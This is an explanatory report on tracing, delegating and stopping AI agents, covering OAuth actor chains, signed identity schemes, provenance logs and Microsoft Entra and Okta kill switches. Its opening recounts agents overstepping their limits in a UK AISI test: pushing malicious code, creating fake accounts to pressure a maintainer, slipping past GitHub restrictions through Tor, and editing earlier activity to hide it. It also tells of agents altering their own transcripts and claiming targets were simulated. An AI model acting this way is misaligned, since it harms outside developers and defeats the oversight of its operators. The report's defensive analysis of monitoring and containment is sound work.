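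Only the operator could have stopped everything at once. Shambaugh asked them to, and he reported soon afterwards that the account was no longer active on GitHub. He doesn't say who or what ended the activity. An inactive account is poor evidence that an agent has stopped, because the same agent could be running under another name.

Matplotlib's rule on human involvement was a small policy-level control, and it kept this agent's code out only because Shambaugh recognised that the account belonged to an agent. This was easy because MJ Rathbun described itself as an agent, whereas the accounts in the British case pretended to be people.

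### The UK AI Security Institute's test

UK AISI was testing how well AI models could attack a simulated computer network. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of the test with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Nine of those runs involved Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and the tenth involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

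UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) recounts the worst case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

The misbehaviour began on July 25 and went on for up to three days before anyone noticed. On the morning of July 28, UK AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. UK AISI acknowledges that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. If the agent had not needed Tor, the misbehaviour might have gone unnoticed for longer.

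Within minutes of the alert, the staff running the test began reviewing the agent's activity, and they found the malicious pull request in one of the runs. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended all the runs and isolated the relevant machines. They also disabled internal access to the most capable models. Stopping only the run that had set off the alert would have been a mistake, because nine others had also gone out of bounds, which AISI didn't yet know.

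Over the following days, staff searched the transcripts of all 122 runs with automated tools and read some closely. The institute then searched older tests. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the later search covered around 40,000 transcripts containing nearly four million messages.

Before publishing its report on August 4, AISI told GitHub what its agents had done. The two worked together to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the users the agents had dealt with. AISI also contacted other affected parties. The maintainer had therefore turned the code down before learning who was behind it.

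Anthropic, which supplied the model, paused some outside cybersecurity tests and tightened containment and monitoring, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. These measures could prevent similar incidents in later tests, but AISI had already stopped the agents in this one.

### Tracing from the inside and from the outside

AISI started with a machine and followed the agent's records to GitHub, whereas Shambaugh had only a GitHub account to start from and no way to trace it to a machine. The maintainer in the British case would have faced the same problem, and Tor would have made it worse by hiding AISI's network address from GitHub whenever the agent connected through Tor. Without AISI's disclosure, the fake accounts might have looked like the work of an ordinary human attacker.

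One agent created several fake identities and left messages on GitHub telling other agents how to reuse accounts and files. Later agents found and used them. An outsider could have mistaken one agent for several people, or several agents for one person, so counting accounts wouldn't have helped much in working out how many agents there were. Shambaugh's timeline has a similar weakness, because it shows what one account did, and nothing on GitHub proves that a single agent controlled that account throughout.

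AISI's transcripts avoided most of these problems because they recorded each run separately, including the model's reasoning. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes that reasoning as crucial to understanding the incident, but warns that it comes from the model under investigation and is hard to verify. Mythos 5 often stated, on poor grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. A monitor that accepted such statements could have let the attack pass as part of the exercise. The Tor alert didn't depend on anything the model wrote, which is a good reason to monitor network traffic as well as transcripts.

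A few researchers at AISI and Anthropic could also read the transcripts unredacted, and AISI was sharing them with METR for an independent review. Having the transcripts made it safer to clean up GitHub, because AISI still had its own record of what the agents had done there.

MJ Rathbun's operator may have had equally useful records. The private messages sent during those 59 hours would probably show whether anyone ordered the attack, and old copies of SOUL.md might show who wrote the lines about not backing down. But the operator chose what to release, and nobody could require them to hand over the rest without a name or a registry that linked the account to one.

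## Recording who delegated to whom

GitHub showed matplotlib's maintainers which account the agent MJ Rathbun was using, but not whose authority it was acting on. A credential can include that information. When one agent hands work to another, the server that issues their tokens can list the agents involved and the person they are working for in each new token. An investigator who later finds the token can see as much of the delegation chain as the server recorded.

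### The actor claim

Most work on recording delegation builds on OAuth, the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may read someone's calendar. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes how a program can swap a token it has received for a new one that works elsewhere. The server can issue the new token for impersonation or for delegation. An impersonation token names only the user, so the service that receives it can't tell the program from the user. A delegation token names the user as its subject and also names the program, in a field called "act" (for actor).

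Suppose Alice asks a planning agent for a market report. The planning agent calls a research agent, which calls an archive agent to fetch papers from the company's document store. The chain grows as follows:

1. Alice authorises the planning agent. The server issues a token with Alice as subject and the planning agent as actor.
2. The planning agent sends this token to the research agent, which exchanges it for one that it can use to call the archive agent. The research agent is now the actor, and the planning agent moves one level down.
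3. The archive agent makes the same kind of exchange to get into the document store.

The main contents of the last token would look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://documents.example.com",
  "sub": "alice@example.com",
  "scope": "documents:read",
  "exp": 1796126280,
  "act": {
    "sub": "archive-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "research-agent",
      "act": {
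        "sub": "planning-agent"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The "act" field lists the agents in order from the inside out. The planning agent acted first, then the research agent, then the archive agent, which presented the token. All three were using Alice's authority ("sub"), limited to reading documents ("scope") at the document store ("aud"). The server at login.example.com issued the token, which expires at 11:58 UTC on December 1, 2026 ("exp", given in seconds since 1970).

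### What the chain shows

If the signature on the token is valid, the investigator knows that the server approved the archive agent's access on Alice's behalf. The entries for the other two agents are weaker evidence because they are the server's account of earlier steps. Neither agent signed anything, so a faulty or hacked server could write a false history. The server may also omit the history, since Jones and colleagues let it decide whether to name the actor.

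Even an accurate delegation chain doesn't show who started any of these agents. The token would look the same whether the planning agent started the research agent or called one that was already running. The standard allows refresh tokens, which let a program obtain new tokens when the user is no longer there. A scheduled job could therefore have started the planning agent while Alice was asleep, using a permission she gave months before.

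The token also doesn't record which task it was for or whether that task is finished. The archive agent might fetch its papers in two minutes and keep a working token for the rest of the hour, or it might lose access before it has fetched them all.

Some smaller omissions could mislead an investigator. The standard keeps times out of the "act" entries, so the token doesn't show when the planning agent handed over the work. If every copy of the research agent uses the same name, the token doesn't show which copy was involved. No rule covers repeated names, so an agent that exchanges its own token could appear twice, and the number of entries may not match the number of agents. McGuinness (2026) adds in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing standards have no consistent way to classify actors. An entry called "planning" could be a person, an ordinary program or an AI agent.

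When the document store decides whether to let the archive agent in, the standard requires it to consider only the token's main fields and the current actor. Earlier actors in the chain are "informational only". Suppose the company's security team learns that someone has hijacked the planning agent. The document store would still receive a valid token for Alice and the archive agent, and the standard would give it no basis for refusing access just because the planning agent appears two levels down. The team would do better to change the policy on the server that issues the tokens, which can refuse the next exchange.

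This restriction makes sense because the standard has no common rules for building, preserving or checking a chain over several exchanges, as Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. A service can read the history in the nested names, but nobody is required to keep that history accurate.

### How long authority can outlast its source

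A chain of tokens may have no overall expiry time, even though each token has one. Suppose the server gives every token in a chain of n tokens a fresh lifetime L, and issues the first at time 0, so that it expires at L. The server exchanges a token only while it is valid, so it issues the second by time L, and the second expires by 2L. By the same reasoning, the nth token expires by nL. The last agent can therefore hold Alice's authority for up to (n − 1)L after the token she approved has expired.

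If no token may expire later than the one it came from, the second token and every later one expire by L, however long the chain is.

| Tokens in the chain | Lifetime of each | Latest expiry with fresh lifetimes | Latest expiry if no child outlives its parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 minute | 3 minutes | 1 minute |
| 3 | 1 hour | 3 hours | 1 hour |
| 10 | 1 hour | 10 hours | 1 hour |
| 7 | 1 day | 7 days | 1 day |

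In the example, Alice might authorise the planning agent at 9:00 with a one-hour token. If the research agent exchanges it for a new one-hour token at 9:59, and the archive agent exchanges that one for another at 10:58, the last token expires at 11:58, almost three hours after Alice's only approval.

Jones and colleagues permit both policies. They say only that the old token's expiry may influence the new one's, and they set no maximum for n. If a server always grants fresh lifetimes, an agent that exchanges its token every 59 minutes could keep using Alice's authority indefinitely. Refresh tokens can extend that authority even under the stricter policy, unless the server makes them expire with the original token.

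Under the stricter policy, if the archive agent joined at 9:58, it would have two minutes to do its work, and a job that ran past 10:00 would fail unless Alice approved it again. This is a nuisance for long jobs, but it is useful when nobody remembers the agent, because it forces someone to decide whether the work is still needed.

### Revocation and its cost

Alice might change her mind before the tokens expire, but by default, revoking one token does not revoke the tokens that agents have already obtained from it. Jones and colleagues accept that passing revocation down the chain may be desirable but leave it to each implementation. If Alice withdrew her permission at 10:00, the research agent's token would still work. Unless the server checked her permission again at the 10:58 exchange, the archive agent could keep reading documents until 11:58.

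The document store could close this gap by checking the token with the server on every request. If 1,000 agents each make ten requests a second, the server must handle 10,000 checks a second. If each check takes 20 milliseconds, an agent that makes 500 requests one after another is delayed by ten seconds. The store could instead cache each result for 30 seconds, which would cut the load to about 33 checks a second if each agent uses one token, but a revoked agent could then continue for up to 30 seconds. Tokens that expire after one minute would give a similar result without these checks. The server would issue about 17 tokens a second, and access would end within a minute after it stopped renewing them.

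These checks only help if the server itself records which tokens came from which. The "act" entries name agents but not the tokens they held, so the document store can't use them to look up whether Alice's original grant is still valid. Prasad and colleagues propose an identifier that the server creates at the start of a workflow and copies into every later token. A server could use it to cancel everything that came from Alice's request, including tokens held by agents she has never heard of. A company can also disable an agent in its own directory, but that stops the agent's work for everyone.

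### Signed alternatives

The smallest change to OAuth would be to have each agent sign its own step. In the "verified" versions of the scheme by Prasad and colleagues, every agent signs a statement when it passes work on, and the token carries a running cryptographic summary of the statements so far. An auditor then wouldn't have to rely on the server alone to show that the research agent took part. The full statements stay outside the token, so someone has to store them. Each token also shows only one branch of a task, so if the planning agent calls five research agents at once, an investigator has to piece the task together from all the tokens.

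*Who is the 'I' in AI?* moves further from OAuth by using no central server. Each agent derives a decentralised identifier from a public key and proves that the identifier is its own by signing a message with the matching private key. The owner signs an ownership credential, which links the owner to the agent, and a delegation credential, which lists the owner, the agent, one permission, a start time and an end time. An action is authorised only if the owner has signed both credentials, the action takes place between the start and end times, and the owner has not revoked the permission. A blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls, stores the identifiers and the revocations.

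The paper offers proofs and a worked example, but no experiment. In the example, Alice lets a trading agent make trades of up to $50,000 for 30 days. On day 15, its response time rises from the normal 200 milliseconds to 280. An increase of more than 45 triggers an alarm, so Alice gets an alert that someone may have swapped the model. She revokes the permission while a $50,000 trade is pending. The revocation takes about four minutes to become final on the blockchain, but trades above $10,000 must wait about 13 minutes, so the trade fails.

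This works only if Alice sends the revocation within about nine minutes of the trade's submission. According to the paper's proof, she has the full 13 minutes, but the paper's example shows that a revocation sent after about nine can take effect too late to stop the trade. Smaller trades don't have to wait, so a compromised agent could keep making them until the revocation is final.

A bigger problem for delegation chains is that only an agent's owner can grant it permissions. Alice could authorise the planning agent, but not another company's research agent. The framework therefore records the first link of a chain well but has no obvious way to record the rest. It also can't make anyone pay compensation beyond any collateral set aside in advance. The owner may be using a pseudonym, and the paper concedes that further compensation is up to the courts.

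In both schemes, a thief with the agent's private key can run different software under its name. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to prevent this in *Binding Agent ID* by making the program part of the identity. Their identifier combines fingerprints of the agent's code and security settings with the user's identifier and a readable name. Before starting work, the agent compares the operator's face with a stored template. It then produces a zero-knowledge proof, which lets an outsider check that a computation ran correctly without seeing its private inputs. Each proof covers the one before it, so nobody can drop or reorder a step unnoticed.

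They built a prototype and measured it on an Apple M1 computer with 16 GB of memory, using a task with three turns.

| Step | Time to run | Time to prove | Time to check | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the owner's face | 9 ms | 15.0 s | 14 ms | 238 KB |
| Check the settings | 13 ms | 31.4 s | 28 ms | 488 KB |
| First turn | 17 ms | 40.1 s | 43 ms | 737 KB |
| Second turn | 19 ms | 37.7 s | 74 ms | 987 KB |
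| Third turn | 15 ms | 38.3 s | 93 ms | 1,236 KB |

Altogether, proving less than a tenth of a second of computing took two minutes and 42 seconds. Lin and colleagues consider this practical for high-security uses, and checking a proof is fast. But agents often take hundreds of turns. If proving time and proof size kept growing at the same rate, 100 turns would take about an hour to prove and produce a proof of roughly 25 MB. Registering an agent on the blockchain also took about four times as much computing as removing it, which would add up for a company that creates thousands of short-lived agents a day.

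Binding Agent ID goes further than the other schemes towards showing an investigator who started an agent, because it records that the owner's face matched. The proof covers only the comparison, so the investigator has to trust the device to supply a live face instead of a saved one. If a schedule starts the agent, there is no face to check. Even when the right person starts the right code, the agent can follow an instruction that a stranger hid in a web page, and every proof would still be valid.

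### Records for the whole life of an agent

Credentials cover the moments when an agent asks for access. In *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue for also keeping provenance, a record of where something came from and what happened to it, from an agent's design through its use. They want this because harm can come from a combination of parts that each passed inspection. The makers of the model, the tools and the platform can then all blame each other, and nobody can show who is right. The record should let people measure each party's contribution, trace it to verified events and step in before the damage is permanent.

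They define a party's causal contribution as the probability of the harm given what happened, minus the probability if that party's relevant decisions had been neutralised. Suppose the archive agent leaks confidential papers, and the chance of this was 60%. If better limits on the research agent would have cut it to 10%, the research agent's maker contributed 50 percentage points. If a better planning agent would have cut it to 40%, its maker contributed 20 points. If both makers could reasonably have foreseen the leak, they share responsibility five to two. Institutions that could have closed the gap, such as regulators, bear the rest of the responsibility, but the formula doesn't determine how much that is.

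Nobody can observe the 10% or the 40%, and Hu and colleagues call their measure a theoretical anchor. As a first test, they trained monitors on logs from four sets of agent tasks, and the monitors were much better than chance at spotting runs that would fail. On web tasks, runs in which the agent had left for an outside search engine had an estimated failure risk of 43%, and the agent typically left 40% of the way through. Hu and colleagues attribute these departures to the platform operator's failure to restrict navigation. The monitor's estimate doesn't support that attribution, because an agent might turn to a search engine when its task is already going badly. The monitors are useful for early warning but provide little evidence about who caused a failure.

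Some of OpenAI's agents altered their own transcripts, so an agent shouldn't be able to edit the log that investigators will use. *AGTP Identifier Chain* (Hood, 2026) proposes that every record of an action include a cryptographic fingerprint of the agent's previous record. If someone deletes a record from the middle of the log, the fingerprint in the next record no longer matches the record before it, and auditors should treat the mismatch as evidence of forgery or omission. This method wouldn't reveal an action that nobody recorded, or the deletion of the most recent records. Hood also wants the caller to number each request before sending it, because a log of actions alone doesn't show what prompted them.

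A complete log can still mislead if its users disagree about what counts as the same agent. *Operational Identity* (Case, 2026) shows that a system can record everything accurately and still split one thing into several, for instance by treating every edited version as new. Existing schemes for identifying agents already differ on this. In Binding Agent ID, a change to the code changes the identifier. In Hood's scheme, an agent keeps its identifier for its working life unless its owner changes, so an investigator who searched only for the current identifier could miss everything the agent did under its previous owner.

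Hu and colleagues respond to the concern about cost by arguing that distrust holds agents back more than the expense of keeping records does. They point to cities where openness about safety sped up the adoption of self-driving cars. That may be true for large companies, but it doesn't show that a small one could afford the paper's requirements. One requirement is to test every combination of components that might be active together. For an agent that can use any combination of 20 tools, there are more than a million combinations to test.

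They don't answer the privacy objection, which is serious. A full delegation chain could reveal to a supplier which law firm or bank is involved in a deal. To detect gradual harm, Hu and colleagues would also track how a system narrows people's choices across whole populations, which means collecting a lot of data about people who have done nothing wrong. Prasad and colleagues offer a partial remedy for tokens, which lets a company show each recipient the whole chain, selected entries or only the current actor. But a service that sees only the current actor can't refuse a request because of who was involved earlier. Jones and colleagues advise including as little personal data as possible, in some cases only a pseudonym. This protects Alice, but an investigator must then rely on whoever can match the pseudonym to her.

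Hu and colleagues go too far in calling provenance necessary for responsible AI agents. OpenAI and Hugging Face used ordinary logs to identify the company behind the July break-in, and a contract can make an operator answer for its agents without anyone calculating shares of blame. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a list of who built and runs each component is enough to identify the parties. Their argument is stronger for incidents that involve several companies, because identifying the parties doesn't establish how much each contributed.

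### IETF and OpenID work

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has published token exchange as a Proposed Standard. The newer proposals are Internet-Drafts, which are not standards and expire within six months unless replaced.

In April 2026, Prasad and colleagues aimed their scheme at SPICE, an IETF group that works on credentials. The June version is aimed at the OAuth group instead and expires on December 17. McGuinness's draft would settle how different kinds of token describe an actor, but its April version expired on November 1. In July, IETF's *OAuth Actor Receipts* (2026) built on that draft by adding receipts, which provide evidence about earlier steps alongside the "act" chain. The May version of Hood's proposal, an independent submission, expired on November 22. Until the IETF adopts common rules, two companies whose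 agents exchange tokens have to agree between themselves on repeated names, lifetimes and revocation.

The OpenID Foundation's 2025 whitepaper on agent identity recommends naming both the user and the agent in a token, but it doesn't define a protocol. The foundation also has general specifications for issuing verifiable credentials, and *Who is the 'I' in AI?* proposes using them to connect ordinary logins to its own scheme. Alice would sign in as usual, perhaps with a fingerprint on her phone, and issue a signed delegation credential to her agent. She wouldn't need a new kind of account, but a research agent owned by another company would still need a credential from its own owner.

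## Microsoft Entra Agent ID

A delegation token shows whose authority an agent has when it asks for access. A company also needs to know who answers for the agent the rest of the time, and to be able to refuse access to many agents at once. Microsoft designed Entra Agent ID to meet both needs inside one organisation. Entra is Microsoft's directory service, where companies list their staff, devices and programs and decide what each may use. Agent ID adds a separate type of account for AI agents, the agent identity. Agent ID became generally available in April 2026, according to *General Availability* (2026), a copy of Microsoft's release notes.

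### Blueprints and agent identities

Every agent identity in Entra comes from a blueprint, a template for agents of one kind. For example, an insurer that gives each business it covers a separate agent to collect claims documents would create one blueprint for claims agents and use it to make an identity for each customer's agent. As Microsoft explains, the blueprint holds the settings these agents share, including the credentials. When a claims agent needs a token, its software uses the blueprint's credentials to request one for that agent's identity.

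The insurer therefore looks after one set of credentials instead of hundreds, and each agent still has its own name in the logs. But a thief with the blueprint's credentials might be able to act as any of its agents. Microsoft advises companies not to reuse credentials across unrelated blueprints, and to use separate credentials for testing and live work.

Agents can also inherit permissions from their blueprint. An administrator can either list the permissions to pass on, with up to 40 per service for at most ten services, or pass on everything the blueprint may do in a service. If the agents inherit everything, they will also automatically receive any permission added to the blueprint later. Microsoft recommends starting with a short list.

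A blueprint is also an account that can only create and remove agent identities. The insurer's customer database could use it to create an agent whenever a business signs up, with no employee involved. The audit log would name the blueprint as the creator, and an investigator could then look up the blueprint's owners and sponsors. The entry is easy to overlook, though, because it reads "add service principal", as it would for an ordinary program, and only a separate field shows that an agent was involved.

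The Entra directory can show where an agent's identity came from without showing why the agent ran at a particular time. Creating the identity doesn't start the agent, and the program that runs it and the schedule or event that triggers it may be on a server that Entra doesn't control.

Until recently, creating a blueprint required a special role. Topedia Blog's *Control who can create agent blueprints in Microsoft Entra* (2026) reports that from November 2026 ordinary users can create one unless an administrator turns the option off. The option will be on by default, according to Redmond's *Microsoft to Allow Users to Create Agent Blueprints* (2026). This will probably bring more agents into the directory, and it could leave a company with several near-copies of the same blueprint. Disabling one copy would not affect the others.

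### Owners, sponsors and managers

Microsoft gives three kinds of people rights over an agent, apart from the directory's administrators.

| Role | Who can hold it | What they may do | What they may not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner (optional) | A person or a program | Change settings and credentials, name owners and sponsors, disable, delete, re-enable and restore | Act on agents assigned to other owners |
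| Sponsor (required) | A person or certain kinds of group | Disable the agent, delete it recoverably, change its sponsors, request access for it | Change its settings, re-enable it or restore it |
| Manager (optional) | A person | Request access for the agent's user account | Change, disable or delete the agent |

The user account in the last row is an extra account for agents that need a mailbox or a place in a Teams chat.

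Microsoft's documentation used to contradict itself on whether a sponsor could re-enable an agent. A later revision made clear that sponsors can't, according to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, an independent log of changes to Microsoft's pages. The restriction makes sense because a sponsor who sees an agent misbehaving can stop it without asking anyone, but may not be able to tell whether an engineer has fixed the fault. It does cause some delay when a sponsor disables an agent by mistake. If the insurer never named an owner, a sponsor who disables the wrong agent on a Friday night has to find an administrator to re-enable it.

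An agent's technical owner can be a program, so an investigator who starts with the technical owner may not reach a human. The sponsor is always a person or a group of people. If an employee creates an agent through an application and names no sponsor, the employee becomes the sponsor. If a program creates the agent by itself, the program has to name one. Every new agent therefore has a sponsor on record, but the sponsor may not know what the agent is for, or even that it exists.

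An agent can have up to 100 sponsors, including up to five groups, and every member of a sponsoring group has a sponsor's rights. With a group, the agent still has a sponsor if one person leaves. But if 60 people can stop an agent, each may assume that someone else is watching it.

### One agent from creation to retirement

Suppose the insurer signs up a bakery chain, and its database creates a claims agent with Maria, the head of claims, as sponsor. Maria requests an access package (a bundle of permissions with an end date) that lets the agent read the claims archive for six months. The agent's software could also have requested the package, or an administrator could have assigned it directly.

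As the end date approaches, Entra notifies Maria. She can ask for an extension, which needs a new approval, or let the access expire. This is a good safeguard because the agent loses access if everyone forgets about it. However, only the access in the package expires, not the permissions that the agent inherits from its blueprint.

If Maria leaves the company, Entra passes her sponsorship to her manager. Microsoft also supplies workflows that notify the manager and any co-sponsors when a sponsor leaves or changes jobs. This keeps the sponsor field filled, and reviews depend on that field. Rencore, which sells software for governing agents, points out that when a sponsor's account is disabled, review requests go to an account that nobody can use. But Maria's manager may become the sponsor of dozens of agents at once and know nothing about any of them.

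Microsoft recommends that sponsors confirm every six to 12 months that each agent is still needed, and that companies search every quarter for agents with no sponsor or no recent activity. In May, Microsoft (2026) told customers that they still had to do these reviews manually. It has since introduced lifecycle policies, which can do much of this automatically.

| Policy | What it checks | Timing | Status in late October 2026 |
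|---|---|---|---|
| Custom lifecycle policy | Whether a sponsor has reconfirmed the agent, whether it has enough sponsors, or whether it is inactive | The organisation chooses | Preview, with a paid licence |
| Default inactivity policy | Whether the agent is inactive | Notice after 60 days, disabled after 90, deleted after 455 | Preview, free, off until an administrator turns it on |

Under a custom policy, the insurer could require Maria's manager to reconfirm the bakery's agent twice a year, allow a grace period, and disable the agent if the manager didn't respond. The default policy is simpler, and administrators can't change its timing. If the agent was last active on January 1, 2027, its owners and sponsors would get a notice on March 2. Entra would disable the agent on April 1 and delete it on March 31, 2028.

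The year between disabling and deletion protects agents that work only occasionally. An agent that prepares an annual report would be disabled every spring, but it would not be deleted as long as an owner or administrator re-enabled it in time for the next report. Administrators can also exempt such agents and add a shared mailbox to receive notices about agents that have no owner or sponsor.

Microsoft does not recommend preview features for live work and offers no service guarantee for them. Bradley (2026), in *Microsoft offers free clean-up for inactive Agent IDs*, advises companies to turn on the default policy anyway, after reviewing their seasonal agents and filling gaps in ownership records. That seems sensible, since a forgotten agent with live access is probably a bigger risk than an unwanted suspension. Similar policies for human guest accounts were further along, and Microsoft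 (2026) announced in November that they were generally available.

The 60-day and 90-day periods would never run out for an agent that keeps doing useless work. If the bakery cancels its insurance but its agent keeps checking an empty folder every night, the agent still counts as active. Only reconfirmation would catch it, and that depends on a sponsor who can judge whether the agent is needed.

### Stopping ten agents out of 400

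Now suppose the insurer has 1,000 agents, 400 of them claims agents created from one blueprint. On Monday morning, staff discover that ten of the claims agents are sending customers' documents to the wrong businesses. The database is still creating 20 claims agents a day, and one in 40 has the same fault, so by Friday morning it will have created 80 more, two of them faulty on average.

The staff can stop agents at three levels. They can disable the ten identities, separately or in one batch. They can disable the blueprint, which blocks every identity made from it and prevents the database from creating more. Or they can block all agents in the organisation with Conditional Access, Entra's rules for deciding whether an account gets a token.

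Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* sets out three access policies for blocking all agents in a tenant, Microsoft's word for one organisation's directory. One refuses tokens to agent identities, one refuses them to agents' user accounts, and one stops people from signing in to agents. The policies need a paid licence. New identities can still be created in the directory, but they can't get tokens either.

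| What staff stop | Actions on Monday | Faulty agents that can still get tokens on Friday | Healthy agents stopped on Monday | New agents by Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten identities | 10, or one batch | 2 | 0 | 80, all able to work |
| The blueprint | 1 | 0 | 390 | None |
| All agents | 3 policies | 0 | 990 | 80, none able to get tokens |

The figures for stopping single identities assume that staff have found all ten faulty agents. If they have found only seven, five faulty agents will still be working on Friday: the three they missed and the two new ones. The results for stopping the blueprint and for stopping all agents stay the same, because neither method requires anyone to know which agents are faulty.

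Blocking all agents stops the same faulty agents as disabling the blueprint, but it also stops 600 agents that have nothing to do with claims. Blocking them all would make sense if staff didn't know which blueprints were affected, for instance because the fault was in a model that all the agents used.

The best approach is probably to disable agents at both the blueprint and identity levels. Staff could disable the blueprint on Monday morning, disable the ten faulty identities, fix the cause of the fault, and then re-enable the blueprint. That takes 12 actions in the directory. The 390 healthy agents would be offline only until the fix was ready, and the ten faulty ones should stay disabled when the blueprint is re-enabled because each identity has its own setting.

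Labelling agents in advance would make this easier for staff. Administrators can attach labels to agents and write access policies that use them, and Microsoft's documentation includes an example policy that admits only approved agents. If the insurer labelled each agent only after checking it, new agents would have no access until then. On Monday, staff would only need to remove the label from the ten faulty agents. The two new ones would never get it, provided the check could detect the fault. However, every healthy new agent would also have to wait for its check.

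The number of healthy agents stopped also depends on how a company divides its agents among blueprints. If the insurer had four regional blueprints with 100 claims agents each, and all ten faulty agents were in one region, disabling that blueprint would stop only 90 healthy agents. If the faulty agents were spread across all four regions, staff would have to disable all four blueprints, which would stop 390 healthy agents, as before.

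### What keeps working after a stop

Microsoft calls disabling a blueprint a "rapid kill-switch" that works instantly. It may instantly stop agents from getting new tokens, but other services will accept any token an agent already holds until it expires. If tokens last an hour and the ten faulty agents requested theirs at random times, about five would still have a valid token half an hour after the blueprint was disabled. Chains of delegated tokens can last even longer.

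The agents' software also keeps running, because Entra doesn't control the machines it runs on. A claims agent still has any documents it has downloaded, and it can keep using an API key to an outside service, such as a courier's booking system.

When an employee asks an agent to do something on their behalf, the resulting token has the employee as its subject, so a policy aimed at agent identities doesn't apply. Microsoft's organisation-wide stop therefore includes a policy against people signing in to agents. This still wouldn't stop an agent that logs in with an employee's password. To stop that agent, the insurer would have to block the employee too.

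Some agents have no agent identity. Older versions of Copilot Studio and Azure AI Foundry, two Microsoft tools for building agents, could register them as ordinary programs. According to KBY Technologies' *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID*, Microsoft began moving Copilot Studio's older agents to Agent ID automatically in September 2026, and every new one gets an agent identity with no way to opt out. This leaves fewer agents without an identity in Microsoft's own products, but it doesn't cover an agent that an engineer runs on a laptop with a personal API key.

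A stop can also affect too many agents. A software company can publish a blueprint that its customers add to their own directories, and if the company disables it, agents in all those organisations can fail. Microsoft has renamed the command to "Disable in all tenants" and added a warning, which suggests that the effect wasn't obvious before. A customer that wants to stop only its own agents can use an access policy or delete the blueprint's entry in its own directory. But it can't prevent the publisher from disabling the blueprint, which could shut down the customer's agents without the customer's agreement.

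### Okta's kill switch

Okta, which also sells identity software, offers a kill switch for AI agents, but an administrator has to operate it by hand. Okta tells administrators to disable the agent's record, the application linked to it, and the authorization server that issues the agent's tokens. Once all three are disabled, the agent can't get new tokens, but its existing tokens remain valid until they expire unless the administrator revokes them separately.

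For the insurer's ten faulty agents, this could take 30 steps if each agent had its own application and authorization server, and someone could miss any of those steps. If the ten shared an authorization server with healthy agents, disabling it could stop the healthy agents too.

No action by the agent automatically triggers Okta's switch. Okta tells customers who want a fast response to set up their own monitoring alerts and keep written instructions for staff. It plans to add automatic triggers.

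Microsoft's Disable button is manual too, but Entra can also block agents automatically. It monitors for signs such as a sudden rise in sign-ins or access to unfamiliar services, and an access policy can refuse tokens to any agent rated high-risk. This would help against a stolen credential. It might not have helped the insurer, because a claims agent that sends documents to the wrong bakery could still sign in at the usual times and use the usual services.

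### The risk of an outage

A drawback of stopping a whole class of agents is that most of them may be doing useful work. Microsoft warns that agents may fail, some of its products may work less well, and help desks may get more calls as features fail without explanation. KBY Technologies tells administrators to keep one blueprint application enabled because Copilot Studio's agents need it. An administrator who disabled it while trying to stop one bad agent could cause a much larger failure.

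Whether a stop is worthwhile depends on how much harm the faulty agents are doing. Suppose each faulty agent costs the insurer h per hour and stopping a healthy one costs c per hour. If staff can't tell which agents are faulty, disabling the blueprint is worthwhile when 10h > 390c, or when a faulty agent costs more than 39 times as much as a stopped healthy one. For a stop on all 1,000 agents, it must cost more than 99 times as much. A misspelled greeting wouldn't justify either stop, but sending a customer's bank details to a stranger could easily justify both.

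Disabling the blueprint becomes harder to justify as staff find the faulty agents. Once they have disabled seven, the remaining three would each have to do 130 times as much damage as an idle healthy agent to justify it. This is a good reason to start by disabling the blueprint only when the harm is serious or staff don't know its source.

Another argument for class-wide stops is that administrators can test them. Entra has a report-only mode, which records what an access policy would have blocked without blocking it. The Disable button has no such mode, but an administrator can apply an access policy to a single blueprint and test that instead. A trial is most useful before anything goes wrong, because a faulty agent would keep running during it. A trial in November would also miss an agent that runs only at the end of the year, and a list of the sign-ins a policy would have blocked doesn't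 show which customers would have gone unpaid.

Re-enabling a stopped agent restores its access but doesn't undo a missed deadline. The insurer would still need people who could take over urgent claims for a few hours. If it has them, a mistaken stop is an inconvenience, and staff can stop an agent on suspicion.

Frequent outages could also make agents harder to control. Microsoft warns that blocking agent identities may push teams to run agents under ordinary program accounts, where administrators can't easily tell them from other software. A team that has lost a day's work to a class-wide stop because of someone else's faulty agent has a reason to do this, and the next stop would miss its agents.

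## An unexplained agent in a company

Agents that run under ordinary program accounts are hard to count and to stop. No independent organisation seems to have published a count of orphaned agents, and most existing figures come from companies that sell security products.

### How common forgotten agents are

The most direct evidence comes from two companies that scanned their own customers' systems. Arrakis Security, which sells security software for AI agents, examined thousands of agents over 12 weeks, according to *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026). Token Security, which sells identity software, published a similar scan in *The Agentic Pulse* but doesn't give the number of agents.

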